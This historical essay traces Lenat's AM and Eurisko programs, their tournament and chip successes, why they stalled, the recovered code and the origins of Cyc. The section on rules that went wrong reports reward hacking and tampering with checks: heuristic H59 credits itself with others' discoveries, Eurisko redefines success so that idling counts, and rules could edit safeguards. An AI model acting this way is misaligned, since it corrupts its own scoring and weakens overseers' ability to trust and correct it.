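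That ship was an accidental discovery. In one simulated battle, a fleet lost everything except a small lifeboat, which survived round after round. Lenat's accounts differ on what happened next. In 1983 he wrote that the design led to a strategy of including one such ship in every fleet, and that a general rule then led Eurisko to look for a ship that could destroy it. In the 1982 article, Lenat and colleagues say that Lenat noticed the lifeboat one morning, that Eurisko had not fully appreciated it, and that "we made sure" to include one. The earlier account is probably more reliable, and by that account the decision that settled the final was at least partly Lenat's.

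The runner-up's fleet also weakens the usual story that a computer found what no human player could, because someone else had worked out the main idea of many small, heavily armoured ships. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) judges that this fleet too would have beaten all the conventional ones. Lenat was also not the only American champion that year. According to Hobby Pages, two other Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments, in New Jersey and Wisconsin, had different winners, and there was no play-off. Both of those winners had conventional fleets, so Eurisko's would probably have beaten them.

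### New rules in 1982

The organisers changed the rules for the following year. One change banned repairs during a battle, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. The new rules tested Eurisko's heuristics better than the first win had, because they made most of the old designs illegal or worthless.

Eurisko had a trial run in February 1982 at a regional tournament in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the organisers announced a dozen rule changes only a couple of days in advance. One limited each battle to forty exchanges of fire, and another awarded victory based on the monetary value of the damage done. Eurisko tried nearly extreme designs and produced a fleet of forty large ships, one for each exchange, with huge weapons and no defences. The enemy sank each ship in turn, but players spent most of their money on defence, so an attacking ship could do more damage than it cost. The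 fleet took two days to design, and it won.

The national tournament was in Baltimore that July. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so beforehand, which in 1981 would not have been long enough for Eurisko to find a winning design. This time Eurisko started with the heuristics it had kept. Most ships in the new fleet were very fast and had no armour, the reverse of the year before. Experienced players jeered at the fleet, as they had in 1981. It won again, and the last opponent resigned without firing a shot because of a ship that was nearly all weapons and had almost no defence.

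The composition of the 1982 fleet is not documented. Pete asked other players for it and got no answer, and Hobby Pages could not find it either. In a companion paper to *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) mentions a peculiar tactic that the revised rules had made worthwhile, in which a damaged ship sank itself to avoid slowing down the rest of the fleet. Pete guesses that speed let the fleet choose the range at which it fought.

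Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* that he was looking forward to the 1983 rules. He later told Johnson that he did not enter because the organisers had asked him to stay away and had said they would end the tournaments if he won again.

### Circuits in three dimensions

The work on chips began in July 1981, just after the first tournament. James Gibbons, an electronics researcher at Stanford, was among the first to build chips with several stacked layers of silicon. Nobody had much experience designing in three dimensions, so Lenat had no experts whose rules he could copy.

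In the first experiment, Eurisko put together regions of silicon and simulated the movement of electric charge through them. It soon produced several well-known devices, including the diode and two kinds of transistor. Lenat and colleagues were not impressed, because they had chosen the building blocks with these devices in mind. To find anything new, the program would have needed much more physics.

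They therefore simplified the problem by representing a device as an arrangement of equal-sized tiles, each of them metal, insulator or one of three kinds of silicon. In the second experiment, Eurisko searched systematically through arrangements and found few useful designs, although a week-long run produced a very compact flip-flop, a circuit that stores one binary digit. One column of tiles in the flip-flop illustrated in the article was not in the design. The simulator treated the column as present because of a bug that Eurisko had introduced while "improving" its own code. Johnson reports that another of Eurisko's designs, a memory cell, would have worked best on the surface of a Möbius strip.

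The third experiment used the same tiles but let heuristics guide the search. Almost at once, a heuristic for making things symmetrical produced a new device with seven tiles: two of metal, two of n-type silicon, two of p-type silicon and a central channel. The metal tiles are the inputs, and each has either a high or a low voltage. The n-type tiles are connected if either input is high, which is logical OR. The p-type tiles are connected unless both inputs are high, which is NAND. The device therefore computes both functions at once. Gibbons made it in his laboratory in April 1982.

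This is better evidence for heuristics than the fleets are, because the second and third experiments used the same tile model with different search methods, but it is only one comparison. In the later work, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and Lenat says the chip designs took ten times as much computing as the fleets.

In 1984 Lenat wrote that Eurisko had carried an idea from chip design to fleet design. He said it had found symmetry useful in chips, without any explanation of why, and later made its fleets symmetrical, citing its experience with circuits. This can't apply to the famous fleet of 1981, because the chip work started after that tournament, so it could apply only to the fleets of 1982. There is firmer evidence of borrowing in the opposite direction. According to Eurisko's record for a typical electronic device, dated 19 July 1981, Lenat made the record by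 copying and editing the one for a typical ship, at the program's suggestion.

### Problems that suited the program

Lenat thought the ideal field for Eurisko was one that people had barely explored, that a computer could simulate, and that was too big to search exhaustively. Traveller and three-dimensional chips came closest, in his view. He admitted that the argument was circular, because he had derived these conditions from the program's successes and failures.

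The game did have unusual advantages. Its rules were exact, so Eurisko could check whether a fleet was legal and calculate who would win. Simulating a battle took a few minutes of computing, and the program could run thousands. Tactics hardly mattered. One player on the 1995 mailing list observed that a commander mainly decided which ships to put in the line and what they should shoot at, so the better design usually won. In a game where the opponent's moves mattered more, Eurisko would also have had to play well.

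The rules also had plenty of loopholes that nobody had found. When a ship's crew took a hit, its number fell to the next lower power of ten, from 370 to 100, for example. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. (No crew in the 1981 listing numbers 101, so this may describe another fleet.) The 1981 ships also relied on external fuel tanks to reach the battle. On the mailing list, a player objected that in a longer war an enemy could shoot off the tanks, retreat and wait a month for the fleet to run out of fuel. This didn't matter in a tournament, because the fleet didn't have to get home. Lenat agreed that Eurisko had found weaknesses in the rules and had little to teach real navies.

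Eurisko did less well in fields without these advantages. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including eleven valuable heuristics. One was to look for a fast way of computing an inverse before using it. But it found no powerful rules specific to sets or numbers, and Lenat suspected that generations of mathematicians had left little to find. Eurisko occasionally improved its own Lisp code, but most of its changes were useless or harmful. Its simulators also limited what it could discover. Lenat's example was that a program whose simulator was based on Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but would never get to Einstein's.

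Lenat also believed that Eurisko benefited from knowing so little. Human players modeled their fleets on real navies, which led to reasonable designs of the kind the publisher expected. Eurisko had no common sense and therefore few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like.

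## Why AM and Eurisko stalled and how Lenat kept them going

Eurisko had few built-in assumptions, which helped it find strange fleets but also let it spend a whole night on a mistake that a person would have spotted at once. Lenat limited the damage by checking the program each morning, deleting bad rules and rewarding good ones. We can call this work "steering", meaning whatever a person does to keep a long-running program productive.

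### The morning inspection

Eurisko ran overnight on one or more Xerox 1100 workstations, and Lenat checked the fleet runs after about every twelve hours of machine time. At that rate, the 1,300 hours he reported would mean roughly a hundred inspections, but far fewer came before the first tournament. Eurisko's record for the energy gun, one of the game's weapons, dates from 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament weekend, so Lenat probably had about thirty mornings to influence the winning fleet.

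Even one morning of Lenat's work could have lasting effects, because Worth decided what Eurisko did next. If he rewarded a heuristic on Tuesday, Eurisko used it more that night, giving it more chances to produce new rules. The creator slots did not record Lenat's part in choosing which rules survived, so the growing number of machine names in them is a poor measure of the program's independence.

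Lenat also steered the programs in other ways. When AM stalled, he added heuristics. He gave its discoveries their familiar names and replaced its slow procedures with faster ones. He did the same for Eurisko in number theory, where he replaced a valid but inefficient factoring method with an efficient one. He could also choose the subject. Eurisko kept a separate agenda for each topic, and Lenat started the fleet work by pointing at "Games" with a cursor, which gave that topic much more weight than the others.

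During a run, though, a user could only make requests. If someone typed in a change to a concept, Eurisko added it to the agenda as a very high-priority task, but a more urgent task could still come first. Lenat thought AI researchers enjoyed watching a program keep control like this. For mathematicians, Eurisko had instructions to defer more to the user.

### Sixty per cent Lenat

Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%. He wrote that the program had come up with all the innovative designs and design rules and had recognized the significance of most of them. He had recognized the significance of the rest and caught occasional errors that would have wasted an enormous amount of time before Eurisko corrected them. He thought neither of them could have won alone.

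The figure is valuable as an admission, because Lenat had good reason to play up his program's independence and still gave himself the larger share. But he did not measure it or say what it included. His 60% might include typing in the 146 concepts, supplying the first fleet and talking the last opponent into surrender, or it might cover only the morning inspections. By his own account, Eurisko produced all the new designs, so its 40% cannot be a share of the ideas.

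If neither Lenat nor Eurisko could have won alone, percentages cannot divide the credit between them. Similarly, the area of a field depends on both its length and its width, so it makes no sense to say that the length supplies 60% of it.

Lenat could have tested how much his inspections mattered by starting two copies of Eurisko from the same concepts, inspecting one every morning, leaving the other alone for a month, and then having their fleets fight. He reports no such comparison. His remark about wasted time implies that the unattended copy would have reached a good fleet eventually, but more slowly. Some of the failures he describes suggest that it might have stopped making progress altogether.

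### Rules that went wrong

One of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited, but when he examined the rule he couldn't see why it was so good. He monitored it and found that whenever another part of the program made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. In Johnson's account, H59 did the same with concepts, looking for the new ones with the highest worth and writing its name in their creator slots. Eurisko rewarded heuristics for the success of what they had created, so H59's worth kept rising even though it produced nothing.

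Lenat could easily delete H59, but it was harder to prevent other rules from doing what it had done. Heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so a rule could have edited any safeguard he put there. He eventually added a small level of code that the rest of the system could not modify. This went against the program's design, in which heuristics, slots and even the procedure for choosing tasks were concepts open to revision.

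In the 1990s, Lenat recalled a related problem. He often arrived in the morning to find that Eurisko had shut itself down overnight. It had changed its own standards so that making no errors counted as much as making productive discoveries. A program that does nothing makes no errors, so Eurisko could meet the new standard by shutting down. Lenat had to add a heuristic that forbade this and that Eurisko could not alter.

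These two failures were hard for the program to correct because, by its own measures, nothing was wrong. H59 had one of the highest scores in the system, and the idle program was meeting its goal perfectly. Seeing the problem took someone who knew what the scores were meant to measure, which is the best reason to doubt that Lenat's steering only saved time.

Lenat did not have to repair another bad rule, because Eurisko removed it. During what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Eurisko had made this heuristic too, so it applied to itself, and it happened to be among the first that the program deleted. If Eurisko had started elsewhere on the list, it might have lost much of what it had learned.

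Endless loops were a more ordinary fault. According to Johnson, a mutant heuristic sometimes appeared that did little except trigger itself repeatedly. Eurisko could often handle this kind of trouble on its own. It recorded how much time and memory each of its functions usually took, so it could detect when one was running for suspiciously long, even if the code contained no obvious loop. The same records revealed many cases in which a rule's quick first test of relevance had become slower than the full test.

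Simulated battles could also go on forever. Lenat added three heuristics, H61, H62 and H63, to detect this. If one side was ahead and its lead kept growing, the heuristics projected a winner. If the strengths of the two fleets stayed much the same for several rounds, as they would in a battle against a ship that nobody could hit, the heuristics projected a draw.

Eurisko damaged the Lisp environment it ran in as well as its own rules. While studying two Lisp tests for equality, it identified the structures for which both tests always gave the same result, and so arrived at the concept of an atom, one of the basic symbols from which Lisp expressions are built. It then overwrote data attached to atoms, which wrecked the environment. Once Eurisko had this ability, Lenat found it hard to stop the program from using it.

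### Running out of steam

Fixing bugs could not prevent exhaustion, in which a program keeps running but finds nothing new of interest. AM reached this state in number theory. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) explains the problem using twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. AM had defined twin primes from primes, primes from divisors, divisors from multiplication, multiplication from addition, and addition from the union of sets. It found no heuristics until the end of this chain, and those were about sets.

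With such remote guidance, AM began to define numbers that were both odd and even. It also explored prime triples, three primes spaced two apart, and conjectured that 3, 5 and 7 were the only ones. This is true because one of any three numbers spaced two apart is a multiple of 3, but AM could not explain why. Johnson reports that the proportion of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10% after the first 200 discoveries. When Lenat added some new heuristics, the rate rose slightly. AM's work in geometry, which had begun well, soon declined in the same way, and adding geometry heuristics only delayed the collapse.

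Lenat later explained exhaustion with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a program has H heuristics and makes D discoveries. Each heuristic contributes to u discoveries before it stops being useful, and each discovery draws on h heuristics. The total number of contributions is the same whether one counts them by heuristic or by discovery, so

H × u = D × h, and therefore D = H × u/h

Lenat put both u and h at about two dozen, so they cancel, and the program makes about as many discoveries as it has heuristics. AM had 243 heuristics by Lenat's 1982 count and defined about 200 new concepts in its longest run, so the estimate is at least about the right size. To get twice as many discoveries, someone would have to supply twice as many heuristics.

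Lenat's other figures cannot all be right. In 1982 he counted every entry in a slot as a small discovery, which gave AM about 30,000 of them. He wrote that each discovery had relied on 20 to 50 heuristics, and that a typical heuristic had helped with several hundred discoveries. But even if each of the 243 heuristics had helped with 900 discoveries, they would have made only about 219,000 contributions in total. At 20 heuristics per discovery, 30,000 discoveries would require 600,000.

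The conclusion that discoveries grow in step with heuristics depends on the ratio u/h staying fixed, not on the exact numbers. Counting alone cannot establish that the ratio stays fixed. Cases like twin primes suggest that heuristics wear out, because a rule written for one subject becomes less useful as the program moves away from it. Lenat had used the 1982 figures to argue a different point, that he could not simply have hidden the discoveries in the rules, since each heuristic had taken part in so many of them.

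### Why meta-heuristics did not prevent it

Eurisko's meta-heuristics, rules for creating, changing and judging other rules, were meant to let the program write the heuristics it needed to make more discoveries. In Lenat's later illustration, a hundred heuristics might lead to 1,000 discoveries, while a hundred meta-heuristics might lead to 1,000 heuristics, and those to 10,000 discoveries. The extra level multiplies the output by ten, but the total still depends on the hundred rules that a person wrote at the start. Meta-heuristics also stop producing useful rules after perhaps a dozen uses, so adding another level would only delay the stall.

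Eurisko did not actually have fixed levels, because any heuristic could work on any other. In principle, new rules could go on producing newer ones without end. Whether they do depends on how many useful heuristics each useful heuristic produces on average. Call this number r. A program that starts with N heuristics will then have, in all,

N + Nr + Nr² + … = N/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. Starting with 100 heuristics, the program ends up with 200 if r is 0.5, and with 1,000 if r is 0.9. Only when r reaches 1 can the process sustain itself.

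Eurisko easily produced many rules. By 1982 Lenat's group had written 25 more heuristics about heuristics by hand, and the program had generated over 300. But its 500 hours on mathematics yielded only eleven valuable heuristics, so the problem seems to have been quality. Nobody measured r, but this record does not suggest a self-sustaining process.

Heuristics were also harder to test than concepts, taking about ten times the effort by Lenat's estimate. Eurisko could test a new concept by looking for examples, but to test a new heuristic it might have to create a dozen concepts with it and test each of those. A bad heuristic also did more harm while it lasted than a useless concept did. Rules about rules take even longer to test, so each added layer of self-improvement slows the program down and leaves more time for faults like H59 to spread.

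In the fleet work, the decline showed in Eurisko's agenda. Eurisko had split Traveller off from its other games and given it a separate agenda. As the program ran out of things to try, that agenda shrank, and after some days Eurisko merged it back into "Games". This isn't necessarily a failure, since a game with fixed rules may contain only so many good ideas. Eurisko's general heuristics worked again in 1982, but on new material that people had supplied, in the form of the organisers' new rules.

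### Too little knowledge

Lenat changed his mind more than once about why AM stalled. He first blamed its inability to find heuristics for the new fields it opened up, which Lenat and Brown still described as the program's ultimate limitation. By 1983 he emphasized representation more. AM's definitions had grown from a couple of lines of Lisp to half a page, too long for small changes to keep producing sensible concepts.

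Lenat listed four things that might have rescued AM: new ways of combining and altering concepts, new heuristics, new kinds of slot that would make the definitions short again, and a good interface to a human expert. He considered the new slots and the expert interface the most powerful and plausible. An expert using the interface would be steering the program, which Lenat already did by hand, so he was in effect proposing to make that steering a permanent feature. However, he saw little use for the interface in Eurisko's best fields, because nobody was yet an expert in them.

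Eurisko had the new slots but still stalled, and Lenat settled on a third explanation, that his programs contained too little knowledge about the world. They needed that knowledge to draw analogies, which he had been surprised to find in 1982 were a better source of new heuristics than generalizing old ones or making them more specific. People can draw analogies between distant subjects, as when a doctor thinks of surrounding an infection like an enemy army. A program with knowledge only of sets, or only of spaceships, has no distant subject to draw on. Lenat concluded that people avoid stalling because they have a vast stock of such knowledge, and that a program would need one too.

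The evidence from AM and Eurisko supports only part of this. AM did last a little longer when Lenat gave it more rules, but they were specialist rules about numbers or geometry. He never gave either program a large body of everyday knowledge to see whether it would keep going. Eurisko's greatest success even counts against his view, because Lenat credited the strange fleets partly to the program's lack of common sense. A defender of his view could answer that Lenat supplied the common sense himself every morning, and that Eurisko could not do without it.

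The economist Robin Hanson took Lenat's side in a 2008 blog post, "I Heart CYC". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had called Eurisko perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, but thought Lenat had wasted his time on Cyc. Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take seriously the lesson Lenat had drawn from it. He found it reasonable to think that programs learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and that researchers overrated the design of the program.

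Yudkowsky blamed Eurisko's stall on its way of searching. He argued that it changed itself either blindly or by simple rules, so it moved too slowly through the immense number of possible heuristics. It lacked what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. In his view, access to its own rules helped little because it lacked the knowledge to improve them well. He also objected that storing sentences as symbols is not the same as knowing what they mean.

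Lenat's and Yudkowsky's views were more similar than they sound, since insight in this sense is a kind of knowledge, but they disagreed about whether people could type it in. Eurisko can't settle this, because Lenat gave it neither a large knowledge base nor a better way of searching. Yudkowsky's explanation fits the poor quality of most of the program's new rules, but it leaves out what insight consists of and how to build it, so it is hard to test.

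### A heuristic that worked once

Kenneth Haase, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the question by trying to rebuild Eurisko. He looked closely at how each new concept was used to form the next. His program, Cyrano, could start from sets and reach numbers and arithmetic, as AM had, and it later became part of his 1990 doctoral thesis.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) accepted Lenat and Brown's point about the fit between Lisp and mathematics, but thought it was only part of the explanation. Multiplication was one change away from AM's starting concepts and divisors were only five away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. Haase was more impressed that AM defined numbers and then built further definitions on them.

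A program has to be able to work on its own output, or it will quickly run out of combinations to try. If it starts with 100 concepts and combines them in pairs, it has at most 10,000 combinations to consider. If it can then combine the results in pairs, there are up to 100 million in the next round. That is far too many to try, so the program also needs heuristics to choose among them.

Haase found that one of AM's most important heuristics, the rule that looked for a standard form, failed this test. AM had used it to get from "same size" to numbers by replacing every element of a bag with the symbol T. The rule sounds general, and it should have been useful many times.

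AM used the rule once. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), a second paper with the same main title, attributes this to the rule's code. The rule could recognize only a handful of changes to a list, such as reordering, adding, removing or replacing its elements. Once every element was a T, the elements no longer differed, and the rule had nothing to work on. Its first success had produced a kind of object that it could not handle, so AM had no further use for it.

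Other heuristics did not have this fault. For example, the one that defined a new concept for the overlap between two others could then compare that concept with a third. Haase's remedy was to make every rule for forming concepts work like this. Cyrano grouped all five-element lists into a class that its other rules could use as an object, instead of replacing each list with the same string of T's. It might then sort numbers into classes too, for example by their remainders when divided by 7, although remainders were among the things AM could never handle well.

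Haase also argued that AM's strings of T's were only tokens, and that AM never recorded that each one stood for all collections of a certain size. Lenat supplied that connection when he typed the name "Numbers". Haase conceded that this complaint might seem merely philosophical, since AM could do arithmetic with the strings whatever they were called. But the label could make AM's understanding look more complete than it was.

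Haase did not think better concept formation would be enough. It would keep a program supplied with material, but as the material grew, the program would still need meta-heuristics to choose promising directions and avoid dead ends. Eurisko had relied on meta-heuristics for both jobs, and Haase thought it had gradually moved toward the sort of general rules he built into Cyrano from the start.

Haase's explanation is the most specific of the competing ones. He identifies a particular rule and explains why it should stop working, and his account matches what AM did. He also predicted that a program with the repaired rule would go on to find things like remainders and fractions. That had not yet happened in 1987, when he wrote of what Cyrano would do once it had made enough progress. His account is compatible with Lenat's, because a program that can reuse all its concepts may still lack the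 knowledge to choose well among them. It does not explain H59 or the idle nights, which arose from the way Eurisko scored its own work.

### The recovered code

For decades, outsiders debating AM and Eurisko had to rely on Lenat's papers. He did not publish Eurisko's code, and when people later asked for the two programs, he said he had kept no copies. On web forums, some programmers doubted that Eurisko had ever worked as described.

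In November 2023, three months after Lenat's death, White_Flame searched the web for the file names given in the AM thesis. The search led to SAILDART, an online archive of old files from Stanford's AI laboratory, where Lenat's directory contained AM, Eurisko and files related to Traveller. A password had protected the directory until he died, so earlier searches had missed it. White_Flame describes the code as dense and often uncommented, in the style of its time.

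Another programmer, known as seveno4, then got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley, a modern revival of Interlisp, the system Lenat had written it for. Anyone can now download it from seveno4's page, compile it and start it with a single command. Users can choose a number from 0 to 100 to set how much the program prints about what it is doing, and press Ctrl-D to stop it.

A version of Eurisko has been running since 2024, which leaves little room to suspect that the program was fictional. Running it doesn't by itself reproduce its results, though, and nobody appears to have published a study that uses the code to measure how much of the success was Eurisko's own. The follow-up experiments that Dietterich found missing for AM are now possible for Eurisko. Someone could run it for a few hundred hours without intervening and see how soon it loops, shuts down or stops producing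 new ideas. They could also remove heuristics one at a time, or disable the protected code and see whether something like H59 comes back.

Lenat's 60% would be harder to check. The creator slots in a saved copy may show which rules the program wrote, but any heuristics he deleted in June 1981 may have left no trace. The worth of those he kept reflects his preferences as well as Eurisko's results.

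## The case for writing common sense down by hand, 1984–1991

In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum used the example of an engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit to explain why people fail more gracefully than expert systems. If the manual doesn't help, the engineer can try general electronics, then experience with the maker's other products, and then tricks that work on most machines, such as switching them off and on or hitting them. Even plumbing may help, because looking for a broken connection is a little like looking for a leak. They thought that AM and Eurisko had also stalled for lack of knowledge, and compared the programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the trees to spread.

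Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed the Breadth Hypothesis, that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires drawing on increasingly general knowledge, making analogies to specific knowledge from distant subjects, or both. They called it a hypothesis because they had less evidence for it than for the value of specialist knowledge.

Lenat and colleagues argued that analogies work because similar events often have similar causes. People notice only some of the resemblances, so if two things are alike in a way nobody has explained, it is worth looking for more similarities. They described how a program might do this with medicine and warfare. Suppose it has already matched bacteria with enemy soldiers and drugs with weapons. It also has a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, but no medical counterpart. The program could propose a medical rule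 and make most of the substitutions itself. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) similarly asked whether there is a military analogue of vaccination. The 1985 article concedes that it is difficult to give an example of such help from a distant field that doesn't look contrived.

### Four hundred articles

The 1985 plan was to get both kinds of knowledge from a one-volume desk encyclopedia. The Cyc team would first choose about 400 articles, or 1,000 paragraphs, that were as different as possible. They counted two articles as the same type if someone could produce the second fairly easily by copying the first and editing it. The articles on lions and tigers were the same type, but those on cheese and cheesemaking were not.

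The researchers would encode these 400 articles themselves. Between 1988 and 1993, a team of 10 to 50 people with less training would add the remaining 99 per cent, about 30,000 articles, by copying and editing. To enter Britannia metal, for example, they would copy the record for pewter and change the details that differed. Lenat and colleagues assumed each person could enter one paragraph a day. Most articles were a paragraph long, so the job would take about 30,000 person-days, or 150 person-years at 200 days a year.

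For each of the first 400 articles, the researchers followed a fixed procedure:

1. Encode the facts that the article states.
2. Move each fact up to the most general concept for which it holds.
3. Write down what a reader must already know to understand these facts, and treat the additions in the same way.
4. Do the same for anything the reader has to fill in between one sentence and the next.
5. Collect questions that someone who had read the article could answer, try them on the program, and add whatever knowledge or method it lacks.

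The irrigation article shows why the second step mattered. It began as a long description of how farmers irrigate their fields. The team moved almost all of it up to the general concept of transporting something, leaving only details such as pipes, ditches and pumps. Evaporation, moving clouds and rain also transport water, so the team could add the rain cycle quickly.

Lenat and colleagues found that the third step soon ended in basic facts about everyday physics, economics and what people want, even though every explanation needs explaining. Their first article was about coke, a fuel made from coal and used to extract metal from ore. It does not explain why anyone would make coke; readers take for granted that the metal is worth more than the coke and ore that go into it. The team had not expected so much of common sense to be about money and motives.

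The plan included two ways to tell whether it was failing. In autumn 1985, each new article still required dozens of new common-sense concepts. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after the first few thousand articles, the rate would fall to about one new concept for every ten articles. If it did not, they would need better tools and perhaps another way of organizing the knowledge. If they had not represented all 400 types after a few years, it would be "time to rethink the entire project". These were useful tests, but they also assumed that most of the common sense would turn up in the first few hundred articles, which is hard to reconcile with their guess that new concepts would become rare only after a few thousand.

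### What the reader already knows

John McCarthy gave the team two sentences that became a standard example: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death, although neither sentence says so. An encyclopedia could supply the dates, but the reader doesn't need them. These general facts are enough:

- People react to an event only if they know about it.
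- To learn of an event, a person must be alive and either witness it or hear about it.
- Nobody can be in two places at once.
- Each person lives for a single unbroken period.

Explaining why the news would have reached Wellington takes more knowledge. He would probably not have heard if Napoleon's barber had died on the island that day, but famous people's deaths are widely reported, and old enemies are especially likely to hear of them. The team then asked why people pass on such news, and settled on the listeners' curiosity and the tellers' self-importance. This led them to draw up a tree of human goals, with survival and emotional well-being near the top. They intended Cyc to use the simpler rule about famous people most of the time, and to reason about motives only when that rule failed.

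At first, the plan was mostly to enter what the encyclopedia said. In the 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum wrote that the team had to encode, "much more importantly," what the writer had left out because the reader already knew it. Looking back in 1995, Lenat described Cyc's assertions as things that hardly anyone would print, such as that you have to be awake to eat and cannot remember events that have not happened yet. The articles had become mainly a way to find such gaps. This made the project easier to justify, because a program with the background knowledge might later read the encyclopedia's facts for itself.

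Lenat and colleagues illustrated how such knowledge could be useful with the medical rule that fails when a patient lies. With Cyc, the expert would only have to explain what "asked in interview" means, by pointing to the existing concept of asking a question, and would not have to list the rule's exceptions. That concept is connected to communicating and remembering, which require that the listener understands, the speaker wants to communicate, and the memory is accurate. The program negates each condition to find exceptions to the rule: the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to tell the truth or remembered wrongly, or the doctor misunderstood the answer.

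Nobody would have to type in a list of subjects that patients lie about, or update it as social attitudes changed. The same facts about communication would produce exceptions for an interview in a bank. This is the most persuasive example in the 1985 article because a few general statements replace many specific ones. But it is only an illustration and was not tested on actual diagnoses. A program that can generate many reasons for doubt also still needs a way to determine which of them are likely.

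### The principles behind the plan

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* centers on the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system performs a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe three thresholds. At the first, a program has just enough knowledge to state a problem properly. Between the first and the second, the level of a competent practitioner, each addition helps more than the last. Beyond the second, further knowledge covers increasingly rare cases, until the program reaches the third and has everything that experts are known to use.

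The Breadth Hypothesis covers what happens when a problem falls outside this range. Suppose someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. A typical factory scheduling program could not adapt, because it would contain only the details its builders had thought relevant. A person would see at once that the machine can still handle large parts but small ones might fall through the hole. Lenat and his co-authors also thought that connecting hundreds of expert systems would require the same background knowledge, since each system had simplified the world in its own way.

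Explicit statements would also make it easier for the program to draw analogies and form generalizations, but a large collection of them is bound to contain contradictions. This is disastrous in standard logic, where any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that making the whole knowledge base consistent was unnecessary and probably impossible. They asked only for local consistency, meaning that closely related statements should agree. Physicists had made progress for decades with conflicting wave and particle models of light. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program that derived a contradiction should treat it as slightly worse than an ordinary dead end, back up and continue.

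Lenat and Feigenbaum's boldest claim was that intelligence requires no undiscovered method of control (how a program decides what to do next). They argued that researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and that advice on when to use each is just more knowledge. A program could try one strategy, monitor its progress and switch if another piece of knowledge gave it reason to.

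The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, objected that this left out how a program would find the relevant facts. According to the 1987 paper, a million entries allow a trillion one-step inferences that combine two of them. At a million inferences a second, trying them all would take almost twelve days. People usually find it easier to recall what matters as they learn more about a subject, whereas a program has more to search. Dreyfus argued that rules about which rules to use might worsen the problem by adding still more entries.

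Lenat and Feigenbaum planned to wait until Cyc was finding distant analogies slowly, through large searches. They would then study what people know that lets them skip most of the search, and add that knowledge to Cyc. DENDRAL suggests this can work, since its rules cut millions of candidates to one, but its builders knew in advance what subject the questions would cover. Waiting was a sensible way to study the problem, but it meant that the claim about control depended on a result they didn't yet have.

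The authors were willing to make such bets because they believed AI was still an experimental subject. They thought people should build large programs and be surprised by them before trying to make the theory mathematical. They pointed out that a biochemist designing a drug uses rough rules because calculating everything from quantum mechanics would take too long.

### A million concepts

The plan also depended on common sense being small enough to type in. Lenat and Feigenbaum relied on three estimates of how many concepts a program would need. The totals in the table are calculated from their figures.

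| Origin of the estimate | Calculation | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|
| The Cyc project | 30,000 articles × 30 concepts each | 900,000 |
| Electronic Dictionary Research, a Japanese project | 200,000 words × one concept in each of a few languages | 600,000 to 1 million, for three to five languages |
| Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at MIT | 4 new long-term memories an hour × 200,000 hours from birth to age 21 | 800,000 |

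The three estimates count different things, which makes their agreement less impressive. The first measures an encyclopedia, the second a set of vocabularies and the third a person's memories, including private ones that would be no use to Cyc. None of them directly counts the unstated facts the team was trying to collect. Lenat and Feigenbaum mention that counting the brain's cells and connections gives much larger numbers, but they set this method aside because nobody knew how the brain stored memories.

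They thought that 20 to 50 per cent of the million might be enough. They reasoned that conversation breaks down when a listener repeatedly fails to recognize the concepts a speaker uses. With 30 per cent of the concepts, and every concept equally likely to come up, a program would miss three in a row about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), which would make for a poor conversation. In practice, people use some concepts far more often than others, so a well-chosen 30 per cent would do better. They acknowledged that their assumption of an even spread might be wrong and said that only building the knowledge base would settle the matter.

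They estimated that a knowledge base of just under a million concepts would take about two person-centuries, $50 million and a decade to build. That works out at about 5,000 concepts per person per year, or 25 per working day, which is close to the rate of one article a day at 30 concepts each. The figures are consistent with each other, but they all depend on copying and editing being quick.

By 1989 Lenat was writing of tens of millions of facts, rules and stories. This could be consistent with the earlier target, since one concept has many slots and each slot can hold several entries. But in the same article he estimates that a six-year-old knows roughly a billion things, compared with roughly ten thousand in Eurisko. He does not explain why tens of millions would be enough for Cyc if a small child needs a billion.

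### Priming the pump

Lenat expected people to do only the first part of the work by hand. Someone who understands engines can learn a new engine by noting how it differs from familiar ones, but has to learn far more if every part is new. He concluded that learning takes place at the edge of what a learner already knows, so a learner that knows more can learn faster. Lenat and Feigenbaum called this principle a "Catch 22" because a program with little knowledge cannot quickly learn what it lacks.

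Reading has the same problem. In "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", grammar does not settle whether the statue is flying. The reader has to know something about statues, passengers and aeroplanes. Likewise, a pen that holds a box is probably an enclosure for animals, and one that holds ink is for writing. Lenat and Feigenbaum looked at the day's lead story in the *Wall Street Journal* and found metaphors in almost every phrase, including a legal "battle" and a "crippling" bond. They expected every new page to require more background knowledge.

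To break the circle, people would first enter a large stock of knowledge by hand. The 1987 paper allows about three decades in total for hand entry, then reading, and finally discovery.

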